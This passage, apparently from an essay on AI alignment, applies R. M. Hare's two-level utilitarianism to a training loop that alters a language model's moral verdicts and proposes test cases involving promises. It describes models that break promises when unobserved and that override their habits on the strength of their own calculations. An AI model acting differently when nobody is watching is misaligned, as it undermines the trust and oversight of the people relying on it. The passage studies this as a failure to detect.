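Two-level utilitarians think such cases prove little. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who developed the view, distinguished intuitive moral thinking from critical thinking. In everyday life, people have too little time and information to calculate consequences, and they tend to deceive themselves in their own favour. They do better if they learn a few firm principles, such as keeping promises, and feel bad about breaking them. Critical thinking, which is utilitarian, is used to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare thought that a good upbringing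 prepares people for cases they are likely to meet, so their intuitions resist a case in which a secret killing certainly does more good. In his view, that resistance reflects their upbringing and does not refute utilitarianism.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats our reaction to a bizarre case as proof that utilitarianism is false. It is a weaker defence of a loop that has changed a model's verdicts. Hare wanted people to stay firmly attached to keeping promises in daily life, and a model that breaks a promise as soon as nobody is watching lacks that attachment. By his standards, such a model has probably simplified too much, since it may misjudge when an exception is safe.

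The reply makes success harder to interpret, because a model with the outlook Hare recommends would refuse to break the promise even at a zero probability of discovery, just as a follower of Ross would. To distinguish them, the developer has to ask something further, such as whether an infallible judge of consequences should break the promise. Hare would say yes and Ross would say no. A model that agrees with Hare keeps the distinction in its habits but not in its theory, which is less dangerous than losing it in both. The loss could still matter later if the model begins to trust its own calculations enough to override its habits.

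The developer can also answer Hare with more realistic cases. People do make unwitnessed promises to the dying, and some patients who refuse treatment have no family. Users may ask a language model about these situations. Intuitions about them deserve more trust than intuitions about a surgeon who is certain that nobody will ever find out, so these cases should come first in the test.

If a model's verdict flips when the side effects disappear, the developer should put the same cases to careful people. If their judgments also flip, that would be the kind of evidence a monist needs. If most people still think the promise counts, the loop should restore J3 along with its reason, that a promise matters in itself. If the loop restored only the verdict, the model could reverse it in the next case where nobody is watching.
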